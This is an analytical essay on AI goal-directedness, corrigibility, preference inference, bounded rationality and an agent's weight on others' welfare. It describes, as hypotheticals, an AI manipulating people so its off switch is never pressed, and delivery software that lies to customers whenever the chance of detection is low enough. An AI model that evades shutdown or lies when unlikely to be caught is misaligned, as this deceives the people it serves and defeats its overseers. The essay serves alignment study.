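How much the claim excludes then depends on how finely we describe the final state. A complete description of the restaurant after the meal would include the waiter's sore feet and his memory of the evening, so a preference for making him run could be redescribed as a preference for his feet being sore at the end. If the laws of physics are reversible, a detailed enough description of the final state fixes everything that came before it, and the restriction excludes nothing. Shah therefore doubted that the restriction would rescue the argument unless the states were very coarse and recorded only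 features that people care about.

He also asked why we should expect an AI to have preferences of this kind. A critic answered that training would produce them. In reinforcement learning, when the reward depends on later results, a strategy that goes in circles scores badly and training weakens it. A preference for endless circular trades would therefore not survive, even though a utility function could describe it. Another reader replied that the critic had supplied exactly what Shah said was missing, a reason to think that outcomes matter to the system.

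### Preferences about more than the end

Byrnes argued in a 2021 post that an agent can have preferences over final states as well as other preferences. He wanted a way to build AI that people could switch off or correct, a property called corrigibility, and he doubted that any ranking of final states could produce it. An AI with the goal that humans end up in control might take power away from everyone now and hand it back much later. The goal that humans remain in control depends on what happens along the way. His paperclip machine weighs this second goal alongside paperclips.

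People mix their preferences this way all the time. Someone who plans to go to a football match wants to be there for the game, and would not be satisfied with missing it even if the world ended up the same afterwards. Byrnes points out that such preferences did not stop humans from inventing rocket engines. He concedes that an AI that cares only about future paperclips would make more of them than one that also cares about leaving humans in control, much as a company that ignores the law may outcompete one that obeys it.

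Byrnes argues that the machine would reject a plan to rewrite itself without the second goal, because that plan would score badly on human control, though he admits that this does not cover accidents. In a later exchange, a critic raised a related problem. An AI that is averse only to committing murder itself need not build a successor with the same aversion, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive has good reason to build a successor that wants this too. Byrnes replied that the goal of keeping people continuously in power would also pass to successors because it concerns the world and not just the AI's own acts, even though it is not only about the distant future.

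The details of such goals can still go wrong. Suppose that, among histories in which somebody presses its off switch, an AI prefers those in which it shuts down to those in which it stays on. One of Byrnes's readers objected that this preference concerns a coincidence between two events. If the AI ranks a history with no press above both, it has a reason to manipulate people into leaving the switch alone. People want pressing the switch to cause the shutdown whenever they choose to press it, and the reader argued that stating this requires preferences about what would have happened in other circumstances. Byrnes answered that he had in mind a broad learned concept that already included such causes and alternatives. He acknowledges in his post that whether an AI would learn that concept accurately is an open question.

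### What did Yudkowsky claim?

A dispute about how to read Yudkowsky also concerns the domain of the utility function. In *Foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard*, Byrnes wrote that Yudkowsky and some others seem to expect ASI, at least as a strong default, to be a "pure consequentialist", meaning an agent whose preferences concern only the future that results from its actions. He suggested that this expectation lay behind several of Yudkowsky's other views, including that corrigibility is "anti-natural".

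One reader replied that Yudkowsky had not said this in any of the works Byrnes linked to. A second reader interpreted Yudkowsky as saying that smart AI will optimise a utility function over whole world-histories or computations, not just future states, and that it will also think in ways that maximise utility. This reader acknowledged that coherence arguments establish only that an agent behaves as if it maximises utility, and that, as far as he knew, nobody had explained well why it would also think that way.

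Some passages in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* support these readers. When Yudkowsky discusses how a hospital should spend its money, he stipulates that the administrator cares only about the number of lives saved. He also doesn't think that only final states can count, since he says it is not mathematically improper to value the comfortable feeling of certainty while deciding, though it would be strange to put that feeling first when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake.

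Byrnes replied that Yudkowsky writes about whether an AI would visibly act against its own preferences. If the AI may have any preferences over histories, no observer could ever see this, because every sequence of actions serves some such preference. He concluded that either Yudkowsky tacitly assumes the AI cares about outcomes of a familiar kind, or his argument contains an error. Byrnes nevertheless withdrew the attribution and changed his question to why someone might expect pure consequentialism.

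The readers seem right about what Yudkowsky wrote, since the passages Byrnes relied on do not limit preferences to the distant future. But their interpretation makes the argument depend on something other than coherence, and the second reader suggested simplicity. A utility function has to exist in the machine in some form, so training is more likely to produce a simple one, and a function over histories with all the properties Byrnes wants might be very complicated. This is a reasonable conjecture about machine learning. Experiments could provide evidence about it, but no theorem about preferences can settle it.

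### Separating goals from mistakes

So far the agent has always succeeded at maximising whatever function we assigned to it. Real agents make mistakes, and once we allow for these, the same behaviour fits many more goals. Suppose Anna buys a lottery ticket every week. She may want to be rich and overestimate her chances, or she may know the odds and think a few days of hope are worth the price. We could watch her buy tickets for years without learning which explanation is right.

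Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this difficulty into a general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treat behaviour as the product of two parts, a reward function that represents what the agent wants and a planner that turns the reward function into actions. We see only the product. Anna's purchases fit each of these pairs:

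- a reward for buying tickets, and a planner that always picks the action with the highest reward
- a penalty for buying tickets, and a planner that always picks the action with the lowest reward
- no reward for anything, and a planner that buys tickets whatever the reward function is

Such pairs exist for any agent. The first uses Shah's recipe again, rewarding the agent for doing whatever it does. Watching Anna in new situations doesn't help, because we can define each pair to match her behaviour in every situation she could meet.

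Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not work either. "Always pick the highest reward" is a very short program, and so is "always pick the lowest", so each of the three pairs takes hardly longer to describe than Anna's behaviour alone. The true account, with her actual hopes and her particular errors about probability, may well be longer, so a preference for simplicity gives us no reason to choose it. The choice matters if we want a machine to help her, because one that accepted the second pair would try to keep her away from everything she seeks.

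In everyday life we avoid the problem by making assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. When a chess player groans after losing his queen, we conclude that he blundered, because we assume that people groan at what they did not want. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we bring such assumptions to the behaviour and cannot derive them from it. The assumptions are less justified for an AI, whose errors may be unlike ours. A system that repeatedly fails to reach some outcome may be pursuing it badly or not pursuing it at all.

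### Measuring goal-directedness

Grace describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Several researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness. In an early attempt in 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed testing whether a system's behaviour is better explained by treating it as an agent with a goal or as a device that maps inputs to outputs. This test can distinguish systems that Shah's recipe treats alike.

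In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues define another measure, which is how much better we can predict a system's actions if we suppose that it is pursuing a given goal. For each level of success the system could attain, we first find the most random behaviour that attains it on average. Randomness is measured by entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. We choose the most random behaviour to avoid assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success. We then take whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the system does, and compare its accuracy with that of random guessing.

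Take the two snowy roads again, with delivery as the goal. Delivery software that takes the open road nine times in ten succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The most random behaviour with that success rate takes the open road with probability 0.9 each morning, whichever road it is. A forecast earns the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it gave to what happened, so this one earns on average

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47.

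Guessing with equal odds earns log₂ 0.5 = −1. Supposing that the software wants to deliver parcels therefore improves our predictions by about 0.53 bits a day. The same calculation for other software gives these scores:

| What the software does | Score for the goal of delivery |
|---|---|
| Always takes the open road | 1 bit |
| Takes the open road nine times in ten | 0.53 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 0 bits |
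| Always takes the mountain road | 0 bits |
| Always takes the closed road | 1 bit |

The software that always takes the mountain road is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero because knowing about parcels doesn't help us predict it. This improves on asking whether some utility function fits. But the last row shows that software that always fails scores as high as software that always succeeds, because the definition covers every attainable level of success, including the lowest. A high score shows that the software's choices track the goal, but we must check separately whether it seeks the goal or avoids it.

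The score also depends on which goals we try. If we replace delivery with "take the mountain road", the fourth program scores a full bit. When nobody knows the goal in advance, we can search a set of candidates for the one with the highest score. But if the set includes Shah's functions, any system that acts predictably will get the maximum score. So we still have to decide which goals are worth considering, as we did in the argument about the diner.

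Later work has tried other approaches. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera (2024) looked for a definition that is easier to compute, and asked whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many sparse reward functions, which reward only a few situations. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) evaluated large language models. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The snowy roads example partly supports this, because the score changes with our list of goals. But once the list is fixed, two observers watching the same software will calculate the same score and can use it to predict what the software will do next week.

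### Evidence of an internal search

Even a full bit for delivery would not show that the software forecasts where the roads lead. It might follow a rule, such as "take the road without the red sign", that someone else wrote after thinking about parcels. One of Byrnes's readers made a similar point about a robot that only wiggles its arm. Its programmer may have chosen the code for its consequences, but running the code involves no reasoning about consequences. The Pong player trained by RL may also act without forecasting anything.

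For some programs, we can read the source code. Deep Blue's engineers wrote its search. People also wrote the planner in MuZero, a later game-playing program from DeepMind, though that planner uses a learned model of the game and learned estimates of how good each position is. When a network has learned its whole decision procedure in training, there is no such code to read.

Changing what an action leads to can help us tell whether software forecasts results or follows a habit. Suppose the red signs stay where they are, but a bulletin announces that the mountain road now ends at a lake. Software that forecasts the results of each route should switch roads before it loses a parcel. Software with a habit would keep going to the lake until further training changed it. Rerunning a program from the same starting point with different roads and bulletins is much more informative than watching a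 single run. Shah agreed that calling a system an expected-utility maximiser is no longer an empty claim once we know how it would behave in such alternatives. But software that saw thousands of bulletins in training might have learned a rule for them too, so passing the test is good evidence of a search only when the change is of a kind the software hasn't seen before.

The most direct evidence would come from inside the network. Researchers would look for forecasts of what happens on the roads the software does not take, and for something that scores those forecasts. Finding both would not be enough, because the agent Shah imagined predicts the world accurately but ignores its own predictions. The researchers would also have to intervene. If they changed only the forecast for the coast road, from the parcel being lost to it arriving, a system that searches should take that road. If they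 changed the scoring to rank lost parcels above delivered ones, it should start finding ways to lose parcels, including ways it had never used.

Results like these would distinguish a search from a habit, which behaviour alone may not do. They would not distinguish every pair that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since a component that picks the highest score and one that picks the lowest penalty can be the same machine under two descriptions. They also would not show that the system is a strict maximiser, because software that forecasts and scores two roads would pass both interventions even if it had never considered the forest road.

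## Why can no real agent maximise perfectly?

Delivery software that has never considered the forest road could do better by considering it, and better still by considering other departure times and other ways to load the van. Byrnes and the reader who made the laser comparison agreed that no machine with limited computing power gets to the end of this process. How far a machine can get depends on what we mean by doing the best one can, which could be any of three standards:

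- **Best actual outcome:** the agent takes the action that will in fact turn out best. In general this requires omniscience.
- **Highest expected utility on the evidence:** the agent is a strict maximiser. It can be ignorant of a great deal, but it may need more computation than any machine can perform.
- **Bounded optimality:** the agent runs the program that does best on its particular machine in its particular environment. A real machine can in principle meet this standard.

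### Choosing a drug that is not the best

*Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) quotes a case, devised by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which the act with the best actual outcome is not the act with the highest expected utility. A doctor, Jill, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

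Jackson gives no numbers. Suppose that relief is worth 80, a complete cure 100 and death 0, and that drug A is certain to bring relief. The expected utilities are then:

- drug A: 80
- drug B: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50
- drug C: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

Jill maximises expected utility by prescribing A, although she knows that A is not the best drug. If she instead chose the drug most likely to be the best, she would rule out A and leave John with an even chance of dying. Over many such patients, she would achieve an average utility of 50 instead of 80.

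Thinking harder won't get her from 80 to 100, because nothing in her evidence distinguishes B from C. A blood test might identify the cure. If it did, she could count on 100, so the test is worth up to 20 to her.

Moral philosophers disagree about what the case shows. According to objective consequentialism, the right action is the one that would actually have the best consequences, so Jill acts wrongly if she prescribes A. According to subjective consequentialism, as many writers use the term, the right action is the one with the best expected consequences. Mason defends a view of this kind but calls it "prospectivism", and reserves "subjective" for views on which rightness depends on what the agent actually believes.

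Some objectivists accept the surprising verdict. Mason cites Fred Feldman, who insists in a case with the same structure that the right act is the objectively best one. Others judge actions by the objective standard but recommend expected utility as a method for choosing them. Mason allows that we use "right" in both ways. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she may naturally say that drug B would have been the right one. But neither a person nor a machine can act on a fact they lack, so expected utility is the better guide to what a capable agent will do.

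### Consequences that nobody can foresee

Jill's ignorance concerns two drugs, but the philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are ignorant of nearly all the consequences of nearly everything we do. *The Cluelessness Objection* (Chappell 2023) gives the example of a doctor who saved a pregnant woman's life centuries ago and could not have known that she was an ancestor of Hitler. Trivial acts can have large effects too. Driving to work delays other drivers by a few seconds, which before long changes when some couple conceives a child. A different sperm fertilises the egg, a different person grows up, and that person's actions lead to further changes.

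Lenman argues that if consequences like these determine what we ought to do, we have no idea what we ought to do. He thinks an adequate moral theory has to guide action, so he rejects consequentialism.

The usual reply relies on expected value. We have no reason to think that saving a stranger is more likely to cause a massacre in a thousand years than to prevent one. Suppose each has the same small probability p, and that a massacre would kill a million people. The expected number of lives saved is then

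1 − 1,000,000p + 1,000,000p = 1.

Lenman answers that the one visible life is a "drop in the ocean" compared with such stakes. Chappell responds that the size of the drop is what matters, and the size of the ocean doesn't change it.

This reply works less well when the distant effects are not random. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls such cases complex cluelessness. For example, preventing deaths from malaria may lead to a lasting increase in population, and there are serious reasons to think this would be good and serious reasons to think it would be bad. Treating the two possibilities as equally likely would be arbitrary. Chappell suggests that we keep our initial judgement in favour of saving the child until someone shows us how to revise it. That may be sensible, but it does not supply the probability that an expected-utility calculation needs. An agent could instead use a range of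 probabilities, but it might then be unable to rank the two options, like the woman with the egg and the album.

Chappell also denies that a true moral theory must always guide us. Suppose the fate of the world depends on whether you pull a lever left or right, and you cannot find out which way saves it. We would not conclude that the fate of the world is morally unimportant.

Lenman criticises a moral theory, but the same ignorance affects any agent whose goals depend on the distant future. A paperclip maximiser that cares about every paperclip ever made knows as little about the year 3000 as a utilitarian does. Software whose only goal is for a parcel to arrive tomorrow is affected much less.

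Omniscience might not be enough to meet the first standard either. Hájek (2024) argues in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that there is often no fact about which action would have turned out best. You might help an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub. If the world contains real chance, there is no truth about how a coin tossed after your visit to the pub would have landed, or about which children people would have conceived.

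If the laws of nature are deterministic, exactly how you go to the pub would settle everything that followed. But "going to the pub" does not specify the millisecond at which you walk in, and Hájek thinks such details could make the difference between a future full of saints and one full of tyrants. He considers three repairs for objective consequentialism. It could count only short-term consequences described in general terms, use objective probabilities, or use probabilities based on the agent's beliefs or evidence. The third repair turns it into subjective consequentialism.

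An agent that could specify its actions down to the last atom, in a world without chance, would avoid Hájek's argument, but it would still have to calculate their consequences. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong imagines a supercomputer that does this for an agent in our world, and he places the computer outside the universe. The physicist Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* suggests why it could not be inside. Lloyd estimates that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since it began, and that a quantum computer would need at least that many operations and bits to simulate it.

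### More options than anyone can compare

An agent who maximises expected utility does not have to know the future, but Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that the calculation is harder. Jill has far more than three options, because Feldman found at least 24,000 drugs available on prescription in the United States, and she could prescribe them in combination, with about 288 million possible pairs alone. For each option she would have to list every way the world might go if she chose it, and find a value and a probability for each. Mason responds by asking less of the agent. On her view, the right action depends on what a reasonable person would believe and estimate, and she accepts that a rule of thumb is sometimes better than a calculation.

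We can study the difficulty of calculation separately from ignorance in chess, because both players see the whole board and know the rules. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could play perfectly. It would follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards to find which moves force a win or a draw. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities. A game of 40 moves by each side gives about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, lines of play. *An estimation method for game complexity* (2019) treats this figure as an estimated lower bound.

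Shannon wrote that a machine checking a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that modern hardware could be about a hundred million times faster, which would still leave about 10⁹⁸ years. At one operation per line, the search would take as many operations as Lloyd estimates the universe could have performed in its entire history.

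Counting lines of play exaggerates the difficulty, however, because many lines reach the same position and a program needs to analyse each position only once. In noughts and crosses, the board can be filled in 362,880 different orders, but there are only 5,478 legal positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), which puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. A machine that analysed a billion billion positions a second would still need about 3 × 10²¹ years to analyse them all.

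Perfect play is possible in smaller games. When Shannon wrote, engineers had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly, since a simple calculation on the piles of matches identifies the winning positions. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that a form of chess with about 9 × 10¹⁸ positions is a draw, and gives each side a strategy that guarantees at least that result.

Decisions outside games can be just as hard. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, gives the example of choosing the tastest combination of ingredients at a salad bar. Each ingredient is either in or out, so 30 ingredients make 2³⁰ − 1 possible salads, which is more than a billion. Imagining them all at one per second would take 34 years. At a billion per second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days, and 100 would take about 40 trillion years.

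A much faster method is to take every ingredient you like. You look at each ingredient only once, but you may pick some that taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. If any combination can taste quite unlike its parts, you have to check every combination to guarantee the best salad.

Stenseke finds similar difficulties in choosing plans of action, working out causes and effects, dealing with other agents and learning. He concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The result covers duty-based ethics and virtue ethics as well as consequentialism, so an agent that follows rules instead of pursuing outcomes still faces the problem. But the result concerns guaranteed solutions to the hardest cases, and other cases can be easier. If the owner of the salad bar put ingredients that go well together in the same row, you could find an excellent salad quickly.

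Planning becomes even harder when the agent can see only part of its situation, because it must decide what to do after each series of observations it might make. Suppose the delivery software picks one of two roads each day and then learns only whether the parcel arrived. A complete plan needs one choice for the first day, two for the second (one for each possible report), four for the third, and so on. Over ten days, that is 1,023 choices between two roads, so there are 2¹⁰²³ different plans, or about 10³⁰⁸.

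A clever method need not examine every plan, but Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this kind of planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe no fast method solves all such problems. When the plan has no final day, the problem can become undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs.

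AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, would have to solve a problem of this last kind. It starts with no information about its environment. It considers every computer program that might be producing what it observes, and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. It discards programs that conflict with its observations and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the programs that remain. Armstrong calls it theoretically the best of all agents that maximise a reward signal.

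AIXI is not omniscient, and in Jill's position it would prescribe drug A. But no computer can run AIXI, because discarding the right programs requires determining what each would output, and some never output anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

A computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, limits the length of the programs and the time each may run. But each extra bit of length allowed doubles the number of programs. A limit of 400 bits, about fifty characters of text, already allows more than 10¹²⁰ programs.

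### The best program for the machine

An agent that can't finish the calculation may be in a position like Jill's. Mason discusses a case by the philosopher Holly Smith, in which a doctor called Harry has three treatments to choose from. Each might cure his patient, but at worst the patient would lose the use of a foot with the first, the left hand with the second and the right hand with the third. Harry does not know how likely these results are. A colleague who knows the odds tells him that the first treatment does not have the highest expected utility, but does not tell him which of the other two does.

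Mason points out that the colleague is using information that Harry lacks, so the first treatment might still be best given what Harry believes. But suppose both doctors have the same evidence, and the colleague's only advantage is a faster computer. Then the first treatment is not the best on Harry's evidence, and he knows it. He may still be wise to choose it if he cannot work out which of the others is better before the patient needs treatment.

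The definition of a strict maximiser leaves out the time and effort such work takes. Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, notes that if calculating takes any time or effort, decision theory seems to recommend never doing it. If calculating would lead the software to take the forest road, then taking that road straight away would have the same result without the time and effort, and so has a higher expected utility. But the software cannot act on this recommendation if it does not yet know which road the calculation would favour.

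Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, distinguishes four kinds of rationality that treat the cost of thinking differently:

- **Perfect rationality:** the agent is a strict maximiser, as if thinking took no time.
- **Calculative rationality:** the agent eventually works out what would have been the best action when it started thinking. Shannon's exhaustive chess player would do this, some 10¹⁰⁶ years too late.
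- **Metalevel rationality:** the agent chooses what to think about, and when to stop, by weighing the expected benefit of more thought against its cost.
- **Bounded optimality:** the agent's whole program does at least as well as any other program that its machine could run.

Metalevel rationality leads to a regress, since deciding what to think about also takes thought. Bounded optimality avoids this by comparing the results of whole programs, which already reflect any time a program spends deciding what to think about.

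Suppose the coast road always has an expected utility of 5.4. The forest road has one of 5.5 when it is dry and 4 when it is flooded, and each happens on half the mornings. Weather records in the software's memory show which it is, but analysing them delays the van. The delay costs 0.1 on a slow machine and 0.02 on a fast one. Three programs would then average:

| Program | Slow machine | Fast machine |
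|---|---|---|
| Always take the coast road | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| Always take the forest road | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Analyse the records, then choose | 5.35 | 5.43 |

A perfectly rational agent would analyse the records instantly and average 5.45, which neither machine can do. On the slow machine, the best of these programs never considers the forest road. So the best program for its hardware can ignore an option, even though doing so keeps it from being a strict maximiser.

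Some program always meets this standard, because a machine with limited memory can hold only a limited number of programs, and at least one of them must have the highest average. Such a program is hard to find, since even 400 bits of memory allow more than 10¹²⁰ programs. A machine could be running its best program without anyone being able to prove it. That program would also be best only for the environment in which we compared them, and it might do badly on other roads.

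### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An agent that has to estimate expected utilities also tends to overrate the option with the highest estimate. Suppose every option is worth exactly 0, and the agent's independent estimates follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of 10 averages about 1.5, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2, because the agent picks whichever option it has most overrated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

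In this example the agent is disappointed but loses nothing, since all the options are worth the same. It can lose when it knows some options better than others. Suppose Jill has a familiar drug that she knows is worth 1 and an untested drug that is really worth 0. Her estimate for the untested drug will exceed 1 about 16 per cent of the time, and she will then choose the wrong drug. If she instead considers a thousand untested drugs, all worth 0, at least one estimate will almost certainly exceed 1, so searching more widely makes her almost certain to prescribe a worthless drug.

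Jill can correct for this if she knows how unreliable her estimates are and how much drugs tend to differ. Suppose that the true values of untested drugs usually vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. She should then multiply each estimate by

0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2.

An estimate of 3.2 falls to 0.64, and she keeps the familiar drug. The corrected figures are expected utilities on her evidence. A strict maximiser uses those from the start, so it would not suffer from the curse. Real agents can reduce the curse, but they usually have to estimate the 0.5 and the 1 too, and those estimates may be wrong.

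### Capable without being perfect

Since perfect play was out of reach, Shannon aimed for a chess machine that played skilfully. He proposed that it look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a rough formula. A queen counted for 9, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1, with small adjustments for things like weak pawns. The machine would choose the move that left it best off, assuming that its opponent always made the most damaging reply. It would therefore choose moves for their predicted outcomes, though it examined only a tiny part of the possible continuations and judged them roughly. An agent can save more effort by taking the first option that is good enough, a rule called satisficing.

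Shannon also discussed a nineteenth-century essay by Edgar Allan Poe about a touring chess automaton. Poe assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally. Since the automaton sometimes lost, he concluded that a person was operating it. He was right, but Shannon called the argument a non sequitur. It would be a similar mistake to conclude from an AI's errors that it is not pursuing a goal, or that it pursues one too badly to matter.

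Armstrong gives a more general reason not to assume that an imperfect agent is weak. If an agent like AIXI, with its impossible resources, designed a machine to pursue its goal in our world, the machine would be less capable than its designer because it would run on real hardware, but it would be as effective as our world allows. Armstrong argues that the designer could build such a machine for almost any goal. Limits on computing do not by themselves require the goal to include anyone's welfare, though they might affect whether kindness helps the machine achieve its goal.

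An agent in a contest also only needs to do better than its rivals, who have limits of their own. Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov despite losing the first game and drawing three of the other five.

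## What does an agent without concern for others lack, and can behaviour reveal it?

The ruthless sociopath that Byrnes describes may know a great deal about people and how they feel, but it lacks any tendency to prefer an outcome because someone is better off in it.

In symbols, an agent's score for an outcome is

G + λW,

where G measures how well the outcome meets the agent's own goal, W is the welfare of everyone else, and λ (lambda) is the weight on W. As before, a positive λ is intrinsic concern, and the ruthless sociopath's λ is zero.

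### When a lie pays

Suppose the delivery software has lost a parcel and can tell the customer that it is on its way. The lie adds 10 to G, because the customer doesn't claim a refund, and takes 30 from W, because he stays at home for days waiting. If someone detects the lie, the software loses 50 from G. Telling the truth scores 0. If p is the chance of detection, the expected score of lying is

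10 − 50p − 30λ.

The software lies when this is above zero, that is, when p is below (10 − 30λ) ÷ 50. The table also shows the case where the lie gains 40 instead of 10.

| Weight λ | Lies to gain 10 if the chance of detection is | Lies to gain 40 if the chance of detection is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 20% | below 80% |
| 0.2 | below 8% | below 68% |
| 1 | never lies | below 20% |

With 10 at stake, a weight of 0.2 makes the software more honest but does not stop it from lying. If the chance of detection is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the indifferent software lies about 20 per cent of the time and the mildly concerned software about 8 per cent. If the chance is always 5 per cent, both lie every time.

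Software with a weight of 1 values the customer's welfare as much as its own goal, but when the gain rises to 40, it lies under the same conditions as the indifferent software did for a gain of 10. Any fixed weight can fail this way if the goal has no upper limit, so a paperclip maximiser with some concern for people would still sacrifice them for enough paperclips.

### Attention without concern

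Instrumental concern can lead to the same choices as a positive λ. Suppose that customers complain more the worse a lie hurts them, so that each unit of harm adds one percentage point to the chance of detection. Each unit then adds 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the indifferent software's expected penalties, so it scores a lie as the gain minus half the harm. Software with a λ of 0.5 and facing no penalties would score every lie the same way. Both would reject a lie that gains them 10 but harms the customer by 30, and both would tell one that gains them 10 and harms him by only 10. Their behaviour would differ only if the complaints line closed, because the indifferent software would then start telling every profitable lie.

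Philosophers describe this difference in terms of ultimate and instrumental desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, someone wants to go to a bar on Main Street only because she believes it is the best place to get an espresso. The indifferent software's interest in its customers is instrumental in the same way.

A single act can be both altruistic and self-interested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a driver who slows down where children are playing, because she cares about them and also because she could be punished for hurting one. Watching her does not tell us whether either motive alone would have been enough to make her slow down.

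The origin of a desire also does not determine what it is a desire for. Piccinini and Schulz discuss creatures that come to want others to do well because having that desire has brought them rewards. The two philosophers call this altruism "non-classical" because of its selfish source, but they still count it as altruism. An AI trained by reinforcement learning could likewise acquire a concern for people, and so have a positive λ, or it could learn to want only the reward.

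### Selfishness, cruelty and favouritism

An agent can be indifferent to people without being selfish in the everyday sense. The entry on altruism describes a student who wants readers to go on understanding James Joyce's *Ulysses* because he thinks the novel is a supreme achievement. He wants this for the book's sake and could be quite indifferent to whether the readers' lives go well. Someone who only does what is best for himself would never make a sacrifice for others, but he may still be glad when his actions also help them, and then he is not indifferent to them.

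A cruel agent has a negative λ. If λ is −0.2, the software counts the customer's loss of 30 as a gain of 6, so it tells the original lie whenever the chance of detection is below 32 per cent. If that chance is below 12 per cent, it will even tell a lie that brings it no other gain. An indifferent agent would never take that risk, because it gains nothing from the harm. Bishop Joseph Butler observed in 1726 that the desire for revenge is not self-interested, because the avenger wants someone else to suffer.

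We need a separate weight for each person to describe favouritism. Software with a weight of 1 for its owner's friends and 0 for strangers would never tell the original lie to a friend, but would tell it to a stranger whenever detection was less than 20 per cent likely. It is not a ruthless sociopath in Byrnes's sense, though a stranger might not be able to tell it from one. Its good treatment of friends is no evidence of how it will treat anyone else.

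### Sympathy and commitment

A weighted sum leaves out some of what we mean by decency. In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) distinguished sympathy from commitment. You feel sympathy if hearing about the torture of others makes you feel sick. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have commitment.

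Sen called behaviour based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because the sympathetic person feels pleasure at others' pleasure and pain at their pain. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that such a person need not be trying to maximise her own welfare. She might help someone for his sake and feel better as a by-product.

The difference matters because someone who only wanted to feel better could take a pill that made her believe the torture had stopped. Peacock points out that pleasure based on such a mistake is not sympathy in Sen's sense, which relates one person's welfare to another's actual welfare. The problem also arises for machines. One reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* observed that a planning algorithm scores its own internal representation of the future. A long search may therefore find plans that score very highly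 for "obedience" even if the machine obeys no one. If λ multiplied the machine's estimate of W, a search could raise the estimate without making anyone better off.

Commitment fits the formula less well than sympathy does. A person may return a borrowed book on time because she promised to, whether or not the owner needs it. We could build software that works this way by forbidding it to lie and letting it maximise G among the remaining options. It would not lie, whether the gain was 40 or 40 million. It would not even tell a lie that hurt nobody, which software with a λ of 1 would tell whenever the gain exceeded the expected penalty. But the ban would not give the software any concern for the customer, so it would still say nothing while he waited at home if it could gain by doing so.

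Byrnes expects algorithms that search for high-scoring actions to turn such a ban into "it's bad to get caught lying", much as he expects his robot to want only to be seen following the rules. The developers in the example would have meant to prohibit lying but ended up with only the penalty of 50.

Sen thought commitment was a problem for any theory that gives a person one ranking of options and expects it to represent his interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. He called someone who has no use for the distinctions between these a "rational fool". He proposed that we also rank our rankings of options. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post about Sen's essay, illustrates this with a person who prefers lamb but wishes he liked vegetarian food more. He may order the vegetarian dish because he would rather be someone who chooses it. In a later paper, *Why exactly is commitment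 important for rationality*, Sen added that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others.

A utility function could still fit a committed person's choices if they were consistent, as one can fit any consistent behaviour. But reading her λ from that function would be misleading, because she may treat people well only because she follows a rule that does not depend on G or W.

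### Alice and Beth

Some people doubt that anyone has intrinsic concern for others. Psychological egoists, for example, believe that all our motives are ultimately self-interested. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, Pam rescues Jim from a burning building, and an egoist can say that she wanted to feel like a hero or to avoid reproach. When a reader suggested that people are mostly kind because of a very specific arrangement of incentives, Byrnes replied with a case meant to remove those incentives.

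In one thought experiment, Alice is an elderly woman whose only daughter, Beth, is about to die of an illness. Alice used to be a hospice nurse, so she can tell that Beth is dying. They are alone in the countryside without phones or cameras, and a blizzard has closed the road for days. Alice can torture Beth out of curiosity, leave her and wash the dishes, or try to make her feel comfortable and loved. Nobody will ever know which she chose. Byrnes predicts that more than 90 per cent of people in Alice's place would comfort Beth.

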